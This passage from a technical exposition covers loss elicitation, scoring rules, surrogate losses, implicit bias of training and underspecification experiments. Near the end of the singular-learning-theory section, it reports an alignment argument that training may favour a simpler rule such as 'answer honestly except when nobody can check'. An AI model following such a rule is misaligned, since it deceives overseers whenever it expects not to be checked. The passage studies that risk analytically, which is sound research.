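φ(y) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(y − z)

where φ is a convex function. Taking φ(y) = y² gives squared loss. For positive labels, φ(y) = −ln y gives y/z − ln(y/z) − 1, which econometricians call QLIKE. It looks nothing like squared loss, but its best prediction for the five patients is also 4 days.

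Losses that look alike can also elicit very different quantities. Absolute percentage error divides the size of the error by the actual value, while relative error divides it by the predicted value. For the five patients, minimising the first gives a prediction of 1 day and minimising the second gives 13 days. Absolute percentage error is popular in business, and between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three of the four surveys that Gneiting lists.

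Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset price shows that an informed forecaster can score worse than a constant guess when the loss does not match the quantity being forecast. One forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and predicted the true mean for each day. Another always predicted 5, and a third always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the informed forecaster had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 22.73 and 7.61. But under absolute error the constant 0.05 did slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.97, and under relative error the constant 5 did best. The asset's median was less than half its mean, so predicting the mean was the wrong policy under absolute error. Predicting the median instead cut the informed forecaster's absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting concludes that anyone who requests a forecast should either disclose the loss in advance or name the quantity wanted.

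Researchers can use a loss for decades without knowing what it elicits. Hydrologists often grade a model of river flow by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of always predicting the observed average. For a single series of measurements, it ranks models exactly as squared error does. But people now commonly average it over many series, and Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, prove that this average elicits a weighted mean that gives less weight to series whose values vary more.

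Suppose the flow on two successive days is either 1 then 3 or 10 then 30, with equal probability. The ordinary mean is 5.5 on the first day and 16.5 on the second. The second series has 100 times the squared variation of the first, so it gets a hundredth of the weight, and the best prediction becomes about 1.1 then 3.3. Hydrologists adopted the average partly because it puts rivers of different sizes on one scale, but in this example the forecast that scores best is close to the low flows and far below the flood.

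No loss elicits the variance. Suppose some loss did, and take one group of patients who all stay 1 day and another who all stay 13. The variance is zero in each group, so predicting 0 would minimise the expected loss in both. In an equal mixture of the groups, the expected loss of any prediction is the average of its expected losses in the two groups, so 0 would minimise that too. But the variance of the mixture is 36. The same argument rules out any quantity that can take one value in two groups and a different value in their mixture. Gneiting also shows that conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk, is not elicitable.

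A designer can still obtain the variance indirectly by eliciting the mean of Y and the mean of Y², then subtracting the square of the first from the second. For the five patients, this gives 36.8 − 16 = 20.8.

### Probabilities as predictions

Another option is to predict the whole distribution of the label and calculate any quantity from it. This needs a loss that compares a distribution with a single outcome, called a scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true distribution gives the smallest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report gives a larger one. According to the review by Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, in 1950 Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and in 1956 John McCarthy first stated the concept clearly.

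Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. In the flu example, where the true probability is 70%, suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted probability p and the outcome, 1 or 0. The expected loss is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 1, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 70% does best by reporting 100%. Squaring the difference gives the Brier score, whose expected value is smallest at p = 0.7.

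The most widely used proper rule is log loss, −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. To see that it is strictly proper, let q be the true probabilities and p any other report. The expected loss of reporting q minus that of reporting p is

Σ q(y) ln( p(y)/q(y) )

where the sum runs over outcomes with q(y) > 0. Since ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, this is at most Σ [p(y) − q(y)], which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. It equals zero only if p(y) = q(y) for every outcome. For the five patients, the true probabilities have an expected log loss of 1.332, and giving each of the four lengths of stay probability ¼ has 1.386.

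Minimising log loss on the examples is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. A later section covers the related practice of deriving a loss, such as squared loss, from a model of label noise.

### Surrogate losses

Sometimes the designer knows which loss matters but trains on another one. This usually happens in classification, where the aim is to make few errors. Stochastic gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights changing the loss, but such changes usually leave every classification as it was. The number of errors then stays the same and doesn't show how to adjust the weights. Even for linear rules, finding the one with the fewest errors is computationally hard in general.

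Designers therefore train on a surrogate loss, which is easier to minimise. Code the two labels as +1 and −1, and let the predictor return a score s whose sign is the classification. The product m = ys is positive when the classification is right. Two common surrogates are

hinge loss: max(0, 1 − m)

logistic loss: ln(1 + e^(−m))

Both are convex in s, so for a linear predictor, small steps downhill do not get stuck in a poor local minimum. (Logistic loss also appears in training on people's choices between two answers, which a later section discusses.)

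Whether minimising a surrogate loss also minimises errors depends on the model class. Suppose the label at a single input is +1 with probability q. For a score s between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − (2q − 1)s, which is smallest at s = +1 if q is above ½ and at s = −1 if q is below ½. The best score under logistic loss is ln(q/(1 − q)), which is positive exactly when q exceeds ½. If the class is rich enough that the score can be set separately at each input, minimising either surrogate gives the classification with the fewest errors. The same holds for any convex surrogate with a negative slope at m = 0.

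Under hinge loss, a predictor whose expected loss is close to the minimum also has a probability of error close to the minimum. At an input where the predictor's sign is wrong, the probability of error is |2q − 1| above its minimum. The expected hinge loss there is at least 1, and its minimum is 1 − |2q − 1|, so the excess error is never greater than the excess hinge loss.

In a restricted class, the surrogate can pick a much worse classifier. Suppose 80% of cases have x = 1 and label +1, the other 20% have x = 10 and label −1, and the class contains only scores of the form s = wx. Any positive w misclassifies 20% of cases and any negative w misclassifies 80%. The expected hinge loss is

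0.8 max(0, 1 − w) + 0.2 max(0, 1 + 10w)

Average hinge loss is smallest at w = −0.1, which misclassifies 80% of cases. The minority's inputs are ten times as large as the majority's, so a positive w gives the minority very bad scores, and hinge loss grows as a score gets worse. Logistic loss also leads to a negative w here. Adding a constant to the score, so that s = wx + b, lets the model separate the two groups perfectly, and minimising either loss then no longer conflicts with minimising errors.

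The score s that minimises logistic loss also gives the probability q, since q = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If a missed case of pneumonia is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat whenever 50q exceeds 1 − q, which happens when q is above about 2%, and can check this from the score. The score that minimises hinge loss is either +1 or −1, so it shows only whether q is above or below ½.

### When no available predictor is exactly right

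Two strictly proper losses have the same best prediction but can rank two wrong predictions differently. For the five patients, whose mean stay is 4 days, compare predictions of 1 and 8 days. Squared loss is 29.8 for 1 day and 36.8 for 8 days, so 1 is better. QLIKE, which also elicits the mean, is 2.13 for 1 day and 0.71 for 8 days, so 8 is better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences in ranking persist with infinite data and see no alternative to choosing the scoring rule to suit the application.

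The choice of loss affects training when the model class does not contain the true conditional mean. Suppose patients with one recorded condition stay 4 days on average, patients with two stay 6, and the two groups are equally large. Suppose also that the class contains only predictors that multiply the number of conditions by a constant b. Under squared loss the best b is 3.2, which predicts stays of 3.2 and 6.4 days. Under QLIKE the best b is 3.5, which predicts 3.5 and 7 days. If the class also allowed a constant term, it would contain the true means, and minimising either loss would recover them.

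Limited data can also make the two losses disagree, even if the class contains the truth. If the true averages are 4 and 8 days, b = 4 is exactly right. But if a small sample gives averages of 5 and 7, squared loss gives b = 3.8 and QLIKE gives b = 4.25. The two estimates converge only as the sample grows.

Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, examined the first problem for quantities such as the variance, which require several elicited parts. They drew samples of 1,000 from Gaussian distributions and fitted families that were too small, such as the Poisson, by minimising a weighted sum of squared losses for the mean of Y and the mean of Y². As they increased one weight, the estimated variance moved steadily in one direction, and the best setting gave one of the two losses no weight.

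A Poisson distribution has a single parameter, which is both its mean and its variance. For the five patients, fitting only the mean sets this parameter to 4, and fitting only the mean of Y² sets it to about 5.6. The true variance is 20.8, so the second fit estimates the variance better, though still badly. It estimates the mean worse, so a designer who cares about both has to decide how much each matters.

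Two recent studies found that training on the loss used for evaluation is not always best. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned (trained further) TabPFN, a large pre-trained neural network that predicts a full distribution for a numerical label in a table of data. They fine-tuned it on a family of scores with a parameter β. When a forecast puts all its probability on one number, the score is the size of the error raised to the power β, so a larger β puts more emphasis on large errors.

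In a toy comparison from the same paper, the choice of β changes which of two forecasters scores better. The first is off by 0.1 everywhere. The second is right except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is off by 2. At β = 0.2, their average scores are about 0.63 and 0.08, so the second is better. At β = 2, the scores are 0.01 and 0.27, so the first is better.

The model trained at β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every β tested, and models trained at larger values did not consistently rank first when tested at the β used to train them. This is unexpected because, for full distributions, every β strictly between 0 and 2 gives a strictly proper score, so one would expect the model trained at a given β to do best at that β. The rankings do not show how large the differences were. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the loss interacts with the amount of training, the model's capacity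 and other settings, but their experiments do not separate these causes.

In the second study, *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025) examine assessors, which are models that predict how well another model will do on a particular case. They tested up to 255 configurations of tree-based models on each of ten regression and ten classification datasets. They then trained assessors to predict either the score of interest or a different score, which they converted afterwards. In classification, assessors trained on the log score did better than directly trained ones on 8 of the 10 datasets when the score of interest was the quadratic score, and on 9 of 10 when it was the spherical score, another proper rule. In regression, predicting a version of the error that levels off for large mistakes, and then converting it, usually worked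 better than predicting squared error directly.

This is weaker evidence against matching the two losses than it first appears. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues judged the assessors by Spearman correlation, which measures only how well they ranked the cases. An assessor could rank the cases correctly and still be far off on the size of the loss. The two routes also estimate different quantities, since the square of an expected error is not the expected squared error. Still, both studies suggest selecting the training loss by experiment. The loss used for judging has to be chosen to fit the purpose, because an experiment comparing candidates for it would need another loss to rank them.

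### One predictor for many losses

In the pneumonia example, the doctor needed only the probability and the two costs. If a predictor returned the true probabilities, its users could work out the best action under any loss after training, so nobody would have to choose a loss beforehand. But learned probabilities are approximate, and an approximation that works well for one loss may work badly for another.

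*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two positive features, x₁ and x₂, in which the label is 1 with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). If both kinds of error incur the same loss, the best rule predicts 1 when x₁ exceeds x₂. If a false positive incurs four times the loss of a false negative, the best rule predicts 1 when x₁ exceeds 4x₂. Each ratio of losses requires a different line, and adjusting the output of a linear classifier trained for one ratio will not produce the best classifier for another.

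One solution is a predictor called an omnipredictor, defined relative to a family of losses and a class C of competing predictors. For each loss in the family, there must be a fixed function that converts the omnipredictor's output into an action, so that the resulting risk is almost as low as that of the best member of C for that loss. The conversion uses only the prediction for the case at hand. As *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) points out, it therefore takes much less computation than training a new model for each loss.

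The method comes from research on fairness. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases it assigns probability 0.3 have label 1. This requirement is weak, because a predictor can meet it by assigning every case the overall average. Multicalibration also requires that, among cases with the same prediction, no function in C has an appreciable correlation with the label. Gopalan and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too steeply. They also show how to compute one efficiently, given a routine that does slightly better than guessing whenever some member of C does reasonably well.

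*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) gives a later, easy-to-follow version of the proof. It uses a thought experiment in which each real label is replaced with a coin toss that comes up 1 with the predicted probability.

1. Because the predictor is calibrated, the converted predictions have the same expected loss on the real labels as on the tosses.
2. On the tosses, the predicted probabilities are true by construction, so the conversion is optimal and no member of C has a lower expected loss.
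3. Each member of C has the same expected loss on the tosses as on the real labels, provided the prediction errors are uncorrelated with how much that member's loss depends on the label. A suitable form of multicalibration ensures this.

Together these steps show that the converted predictions do at least as well as every member of C on the real labels.

Later work has looked for less demanding versions. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) starts from an existing predictor and learns a single correction to its outputs that does at least nearly as well as any correction in some class, for all decision tasks at once. One method that achieves this, dating from 1955, replaces each prediction with the observed frequency of label 1 among the cases that received it, then merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are in the wrong order. If predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 went to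 equally many cases and the observed frequencies were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the last two would both become 0.4. The method minimises squared loss among order-preserving corrections, but its guarantee covers other losses too.

Omniprediction removes the need to choose a loss before training, so an engineer doesn't have to guess how a clinic will weigh missed cases against false alarms, and two clinics with different priorities can share a predictor. Each clinic still has to state its own loss before it can act. When labels take more than two values, the predictor has to return more than an average, because the median stay of 2 days can't be calculated from the mean of 4. Gopalan and colleagues extend their results to such labels by having the predictor return a distribution.

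Multicalibration over C is not always enough to guarantee omniprediction for non-convex losses. The guarantee also compares the omnipredictor only with members of C, so if they are all poor, the omnipredictor may be too. Omniprediction also leaves the designer's choice of label and distribution P unchanged. The four tied fire alarms are all perfectly multicalibrated, whatever C contains, because none is ever wrong under P. Each is therefore an omnipredictor, so omniprediction gives no reason to prefer OR to AND.

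## How training selects among functions with equal loss

When several predictors have equal loss, the one that training returns depends on the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the architecture (the arrangement of units and connections that turns weights into a function) and the initial weights. For linear regression, one can work out by hand which predictor training returns.

### Gradient descent in a linear model

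Take a single training example with two features, x = (1,1), and label y = 1. A linear predictor returns w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so every pair of weights that adds up to 1 has zero loss. Gradient descent on squared loss repeatedly adds to the weights a small multiple of

−2(w·x − y) x

Everything in front of the final x is a number, so each step moves the weights in the direction of x or directly away from it. With a step size of 0.1, weights that start at (0, 0) move to (0.2, 0.2), then to (0.32, 0.32), and approach (0.5, 0.5), where the error is zero.

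With several examples, each step is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Weights that start at zero therefore end at some w that is also such a sum. Any other solution has the form w + v, where v changes none of the training predictions. This puts v at right angles to every training input, and so to w, and by Pythagoras

|w + v|² = |w|² + |v|²

So w has the smallest norm, or length, of all the solutions. In general, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, so from (0.6, 0) it reaches (0.8, 0.2).

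If the second feature is recorded in units half the size, the same example reads (1,2). Each step is now along (1,2), and the weights end at (0.2, 0.4). The prediction for an input with only the first feature falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the prediction for one with only the second rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The example carries the same information and the loss is again zero, but the change of units has changed the learned function. A feature with larger values contributes more to the prediction for the same weight, so the solution with the smallest norm relies on it more.

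The function that training reaches also depends on the optimiser. With x = (1,2), a method that moves only the weight with the steepest slope ends at (0, 0.5), so the first feature has no effect on the prediction. A method that moves both weights by equal amounts, using only the sign of each slope, ends at (⅓, ⅓).

The choice of loss also affects which function training selects. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites results that gradient descent tends towards small weights under squared loss and towards a large margin under logistic loss. The margin is the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example. When a linear rule can separate the classes, logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights keep growing while their direction converges.

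This is enough to choose a fire alarm. If both sensors read 0 or 1, the boundary with the largest margin lies halfway between (0,0) and (1,1), and the two unseen inputs fall exactly on it. If the engineer records smoke as 0 or 2 instead, the score becomes proportional to

0.4 × heat + 0.8 × smoke − 1

Smoke without heat now scores 0.6 and heat without smoke scores −0.6, so the alarm copies the smoke sensor. Doubling the heat reading would have made it copy the heat sensor. Engineers often rescale all features to the same spread before training, which removes the dependence on units. But rescaling is also a choice, since it assumes that features that vary equally in the training data should have equal influence.

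### Singular learning theory

The 2022 survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* uses the term "implicit bias" for such preferences of gradient-based training. According to the survey, theoretical understanding of why deep networks do well on new data is still limited. One difficulty is that a network can compute the same function with many settings of its weights.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, starts from this fact. It mostly studies Bayesian inference, which begins with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and multiplies it by exp(−n × loss), where n is the number of examples and the loss is the average log loss on them. Adding up the results over a region of weights gives a total Z, and the region's posterior probability is proportional to Z. The free energy of the region is −log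 Z. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give Watanabe's approximation for a region around a good solution:

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ log n

The number λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. To see where the second term comes from, note that after n examples, only weights whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep much of their probability. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in each of d directions, those weights lie within about 1/√n of the minimum in every direction. They fill a volume proportional to n^(−d/2), so λ = d/2. Directions in which the weights can move without changing the function don't count towards d. In a model with two weights, λ is 1 if both affect the loss in this way and ½ if only one does. (Where the loss rises more slowly than the square, λ can be smaller still.)

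A solution is "simple" in this sense if few combinations of its weights need precise values, so even a very large network can have a simple solution. This fits the observation in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) that the network that did best on new data had around 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training set.

If two solutions have equal loss, the first terms of their free energies cancel, and the posterior odds in favour of the simpler one are about n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 2 and a million examples, the odds are (10⁶)² = 10¹² to 1. The approximation leaves out constant factors that would change this figure but would hardly affect the conclusion.

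In the linear example, all the pairs of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 have λ = ½, so the relative probabilities of these solutions depend on the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior centred on zero, a small neighbourhood of (0.5, 0.5) is only about 1.28 times as probable as one of the same size around (1, 0), however many copies of the training example are added.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent does not sample from the posterior. They cite experiments in which Carroll and colleagues trained small transformers to do linear regression from examples in their input. The networks first approached a solution that worked on new regression problems, then moved to one that had memorised the training problems and had a higher estimated λ. Bayesian inference would make the same switch as n grows, but the experiments cover only one task, and the analogy between training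 steps and examples remains a hypothesis.

### Testing for a simplicity preference

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested for such a preference on problems small enough to examine closely. Their networks learned functions of seven bits, which have 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs. Each network trained on 64 inputs until it made no errors on them, then was tested on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions (2⁶⁴) fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better on the test than chance.

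The experimenters first drew random weights for untrained networks 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity K by how short a standard compression method could make the list of its 128 outputs. With ordinary random weights, the probability of a given function fell roughly as 2^(−K). The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so the two effects nearly cancel, and an untrained network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

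In networks with one type of unit, drawing the initial weights from a distribution eight times as wide weakened the preference for simple functions. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions are so numerous that random weights almost always produced one.

They then trained both kinds of network from 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with the stronger bias toward simple functions made far fewer test errors. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that neither can have an advantage averaged over all targets. The function that the strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the target. When networks were trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on 5,000 from CIFAR10, drawing the initial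 weights from a wider distribution and adding layers each led to worse performance on new images.

Changing the spread of the initial weights changes both where gradient descent starts and which functions random weights produce, so the comparison alone cannot separate the two effects. But Mingard and colleagues also predicted the complexity of the learned functions from the untrained networks and the data, without using any information about gradient descent. Their predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks. This is good evidence that, in small networks of this kind, much of the preference exists before training starts.

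### Optimiser or architecture

If the architecture is responsible for the preference, a much cruder method than gradient descent should produce it too. In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first showed that bad solutions exist by training networks to fit 11 examples and fail on five others. They then tested guess and check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly.

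The main tests used LeNet, an image network with more than 10,000 parameters, on two classes of image with between 2 and 32 training examples. Some weight settings fit the training set perfectly but misclassify all 10,000 test images. Guess and check could have selected one of those, but Chiang and colleagues found that it reached test accuracy comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among the weights that fit the training data, those that do well on new data occupy more of the weight space.

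Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by their training loss after rescaling the weights, and compared only networks in the same group. Chiang acknowledged in a talk that without this grouping gradient descent would do much better, because guess and check mostly finds networks with a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of the agreement between gradient descent and guess and check to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn these weights uniformly between −1 and 1, which gives a network large scores. Once the network classifies every example correctly, its loss is so small that training practically stops. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and these starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard, smaller initialisation, gradient descent rose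 to 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number does not change this network's classifications.

Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved the test performance of almost all of them. Widening the layers helped gradient descent but made little difference to guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute that benefit to the optimiser. Adding layers made guess and check worse, and either hurt gradient descent or didn't help it. They attribute this effect to the architecture.

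All this concerns tiny training sets. Randomly assigned labels would match 32 two-class examples about once in four billion tries, so guess and check quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) handles larger sets with a method from statistical physics that estimates how many weight settings have a given training and test accuracy. It applies the method to networks whose weights are all either −1 or 1. The table gives test accuracy for the paper's basic architecture, in per cent, where "random" means the most common accuracy among networks that fit the training set. Fashion-MNIST consists of pictures of clothing.

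| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

On MNIST, the gap fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. For all three architectures and both datasets, it was smaller with 600 images than with 30. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and found that the most common solutions often did at least as well as those from gradient descent.

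The trend is less clear when counting errors. On MNIST, a typical random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Part of the shrinking gap on MNIST may come from both methods approaching 100% accuracy. Pakman and colleagues stress that networks with two-valued weights also differ from those in ordinary use.

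*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for neural networks. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the model gets wider, and that gradient descent can beat it. It also proves that guess and check generalises better as the model gets deeper, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in image networks.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a guarantee for networks that someone picks uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. Suppose a small network with w units in each of d layers would explain the labels, and the network in use has W units in each of D layers. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the probability of a wrong prediction is then at most

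w d W D / n

The proof relies on the many ways a large network can compute the same function as a small one. If the spare units have no influence on the w useful ones in each layer, the connections into the spare units can take almost any value. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights then need particular values. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that is 100,000 out of 10 million. Functions that a small network can compute therefore occupy far more volume than their number would suggest. This is the weighted union bound from the section on empirical risk, with volume as the weight.

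The guarantee shows that large networks can do well on new data without help from the optimiser, provided a small network explains the labels and there are enough examples. But it gives only an upper limit on the error, and gradient descent may do considerably better. The experiments suggest it often does, so the architecture and the optimiser both seem to contribute, in proportions that depend on width, depth, initial weights and the amount of data.

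### A simple function need not be the target

These results describe which functions training tends to find, not whether a designer should want them. Pakman and colleagues point out that performance on new data depends on what those data are, so the training set alone does not determine it. The volume hypothesis can therefore hold only for some targets and distributions.

Bayesian inference can justify a preference among the four fire alarms only through the prior. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) argues that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, is an objective part of Bayesian comparison because of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the data. A flexible hypothesis spreads its probability over many possible datasets and so gives less to each. But the four alarms each give the recorded labels probability 1, so every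 Bayes factor between them is 1 and the data leave the prior odds unchanged. When a network's weights produce odds of 10¹² to 1, those odds depend on a prior over weights, which a designer may have chosen because it makes training fast. They provide little information about fires unless the designer has some reason to think that the prior suits fires.

Swapping 0 and 1 in both the readings and the labels turns AND into OR, and OR into AND, but leaves the training examples looking the same. Simplicity can therefore favour one over the other only through the way the data are coded, as with the recoded sensor readings in the first section.

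*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems which engineers have failed to solve for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A simple predictor that appears to solve one probably relies on a superficial feature that will fail elsewhere, even if it does well on held-out test data. The paper therefore uses a low-capacity network to detect such shortcuts. If this network succeeds on a supposedly hard problem, the dataset probably contains a shortcut. When the target really is simple, this policy would count against the correct predictor.

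Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the same concern to AI alignment. They argue that most current methods work by changing the training data, for example by fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour or on people's preferences between answers, and so affect the network's internal workings only indirectly. The intended behaviour may involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, while a cruder rule that agrees with it on most training inputs could be much simpler. If both have the same loss, λ favours the cruder rule.

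Training can favour the crude rule even if the intended behaviour has the lowest loss. Suppose the crude rule's loss is higher by 0.001 per example and its λ is lower by 2. The odds in its favour are about n² × exp(−0.001n). They are about 370,000 to 1 with 1,000 examples and roughly even with 20,000. With 100,000, the odds favour the intended behaviour by more than 10³³ to 1. Enough data solves the problem in this example, but a rule that misbehaves only in rare situations adds very little to the average loss. If the difference is a billionth per example, the odds become even only at about 50 billion examples.

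Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The calculation is Bayesian and assumes that the misaligned solution is simpler than the aligned one. They make this plausible for complex human values but do not measure it in any real system. The aligned solution could instead be the simpler one, since "answer honestly" may be simpler than "answer honestly except when nobody can check".

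They also consider the objection that alignment can continue by trial and error, as most of machine learning has. They reply that engineers built steam engines without thermodynamics, but needed the theory once higher pressures and temperatures began to cause fatal accidents. The analogy supports looking for a theory of how data shape what a network learns, but it is no evidence that singular learning theory will be that theory. Another objection is that such understanding may be out of reach, in which case effort would be better spent on safeguards around deployed systems. They answer that researchers have already found interpretable structure inside large language models, but concede that the degree of understanding safety requires may be unattainable.

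## Experiments on equally accurate models that behave differently

If the choice among tied predictors depends on details such as the initial weights, training the same system twice may produce two models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers can check this by retraining. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, reports the best-known experiments of this kind and made "underspecification" the usual name for the problem.

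### Retraining with a different random seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many predictors with similar risk, as with the four fire alarms. The pipeline includes everything from the model class and the data to the final check on held-out examples.

The paper's simplest example uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and 4.5% in the second. In the simulations, different fits predicted peaks that were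 orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined which fit gradient descent found.

Nobody can list all the tied predictors of a large neural network, so the researchers sampled them. They trained each network several times, changing only a minor detail such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights, among other things. They confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores, then compared the copies on stress tests, which examine behaviour that the held-out score does not measure. A stress test may compare subgroups of the ordinary test data, use data from a shifted distribution, or change one thing about an input to see whether the prediction changes.

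The image recognition experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary test pictures averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation across copies of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

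A second system uses hospital records, here from 703,782 American patients, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Fifteen copies, which differed in their random seeds and in one type of internal unit, scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure of detection accuracy. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, because both reflect hospital routine at least as much as the patient's condition. The copies' scores fell and varied more widely. Two copies that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

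In a language experiment, researchers fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, with different random seeds to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed about equally well with human ratings, but differed in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between those links and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a related task, working out which person a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 among different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation almost as much as changing the type.

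The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. For ten copies of a skin-disease model, the variation was unusually large for only one of four skin types, with a p-value of 0.03. With four independent comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time.

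### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, examined more closely what such copies had learned. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small final layer varied.

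On held-out sentence pairs from MNLI, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of pairs on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, where the two sentences in a pair can use the same words but differ in meaning. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs that swap the subject and object in this way, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

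In MNLI, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it, so a rule that checks only for shared words does well. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the better copies used syntax, while the others treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The weights of the two groups also lie in separate low-loss regions.

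The copies shared their training data, so the data cannot have determined which rule each one learned. The judgement of which rule is right comes from the people who labelled HANS using their knowledge of English, not from the experiment itself. In the kidney example, the right rule would depend on the hospital, since a model that uses the timing of blood tests may work well wherever the routine stays the same.

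Agreement between copies is harder to interpret. All 100 copies scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences, where the model must recognise that "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers". The data may favour the wrong rule, or they may leave the choice open while training settles it the same way every time, possibly because of the preferences described in the previous section. Retraining with new seeds cannot distinguish these explanations, so a lack of variation between copies does not show that the data determined their behaviour.

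### When the best predictor needs a misleading feature

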